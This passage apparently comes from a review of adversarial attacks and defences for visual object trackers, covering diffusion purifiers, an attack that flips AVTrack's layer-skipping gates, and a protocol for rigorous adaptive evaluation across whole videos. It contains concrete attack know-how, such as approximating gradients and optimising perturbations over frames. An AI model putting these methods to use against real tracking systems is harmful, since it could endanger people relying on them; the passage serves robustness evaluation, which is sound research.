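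Some purifiers hold up better than others. TARO combines denoised versions of the image at two or three noise levels, and Wesego and Rooshenas report that it improves robustness under several adaptive attacks, including DiffBreak. Even so, repeated corrections of this size should lower expectations for DiffPure in front of a tracker. DiffPure was already weak against RTAA, even though that attack was not adapted to it.

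### An attack aimed at the tracker's own switches

Liang and colleagues' 2026 attack shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing how a mechanism works, although they did not test a defence. AVTrack saves time by skipping some of its layers. A small gate in front of each of these layers computes a score and runs the layer only if the score passes a threshold. When the score is near the threshold, a tiny change in the frame can switch the whole layer on or off.

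The attack trains a generator to flip as many gates as possible over segments of nine frames. On DTB70 it lowers AVTrack's precision from 84.3 to 16.1. RTAA does nearly as much damage, but AVTrack runs at 4.6 frames per second under RTAA and at 62.5 under the new attack. Without the part of the loss that targets the gates, precision falls only to 52.7.

In a further experiment, Liang and colleagues kept the perturbed frames but forced the gates back to their clean-video settings. Success rose from 8.2 to 50.4, compared with 65.0 on clean video, so the flipped gates caused most of the drop.

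Some tracking defences contain switches of the same kind. LRR has a rule that lets it skip frames, and the defence against IoU Attack chooses among four filters. An attacker could steer that choice towards the filter that works worst.

Liang and colleagues mention randomising the gates as a possible defence, but an attacker could counter this by averaging over random runs. They also suggest replacing the hard threshold with a gradual one, which removes the jump but gives the attacker a smoother gradient to follow.

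### What a convincing test would need

Defenders should first fix the whole system, including every threshold and hand-set weight, and state which crops the attacker can change and by how much. The attacker should know the design and have access to the weights. Athalye and colleagues add that a test should not artificially limit the attacker's computing time, because a defence that only slows attacks does not make the tracker more robust. Live video does limit how long an attack can take, but results under that limit should be reported separately.

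The attack should follow gradients through everything between the camera frame and the predicted box. It should use real gradients where they exist, approximate them where they don't, and average them over repeated runs where the defence is random. Adding more steps should eventually stop making the attack stronger. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, tracking should fail completely, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. This check would have shown that the adaptive IoU Attack was faulty.

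Tracking adds a requirement that image tests don't have. The attacker should optimise the perturbations over the whole video:

$$\max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty,\dots,\|\delta_T\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}L\Big(f\big(z,\;g_t(I_1+\delta_1,\dots,I_t+\delta_t;\;b_{t-1})\big)\Big)$$

Here $g_t$ crops frame $t$ around the previous box $b_{t-1}$ and cleans the crop, using whatever the defence keeps from earlier frames. An attack that treats each frame separately can miss perturbations that do little harm in the current frame but a lot in later ones. With LRR, for example, an attacker who plans ahead can give neighbouring frames a shared pattern that survives the reconstruction.

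The tracker's choice of the highest-scoring candidate has no useful derivative, but the attacker can replace it with a weighted average of the candidates on the backward pass. Memory is the other difficulty. Short overlapping windows, like the nine-frame segments of Liang and colleagues, would capture most of LRR's five-frame history, and the segment-by-segment method of Kang and colleagues could extend these windows. To cause slow drift over hundreds of frames, the attacker would still need longer windows or a loss that rewards small offsets in a consistent direction.

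Such a test takes a lot of computation but is possible. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) follows a now common protocol for diffusion purifiers, with 200 attack steps and 20 random samples per step, or 4,000 passes per image. LRR has no random step, so 200 passes per frame would be enough. At 140 ms per pass, a 20-second video with 600 frames would take a little under five hours. *Divide and Conquer* limits the computation by testing on 512 randomly chosen images, and a tracking test could likewise use a random sample of videos.

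The undefended tracker should face an equally strong attack, optimised over the same videos with the same budget. With a weaker attack, the attacked score used to calculate the recovered share would be too high, which would understate the damage the defence had to repair.
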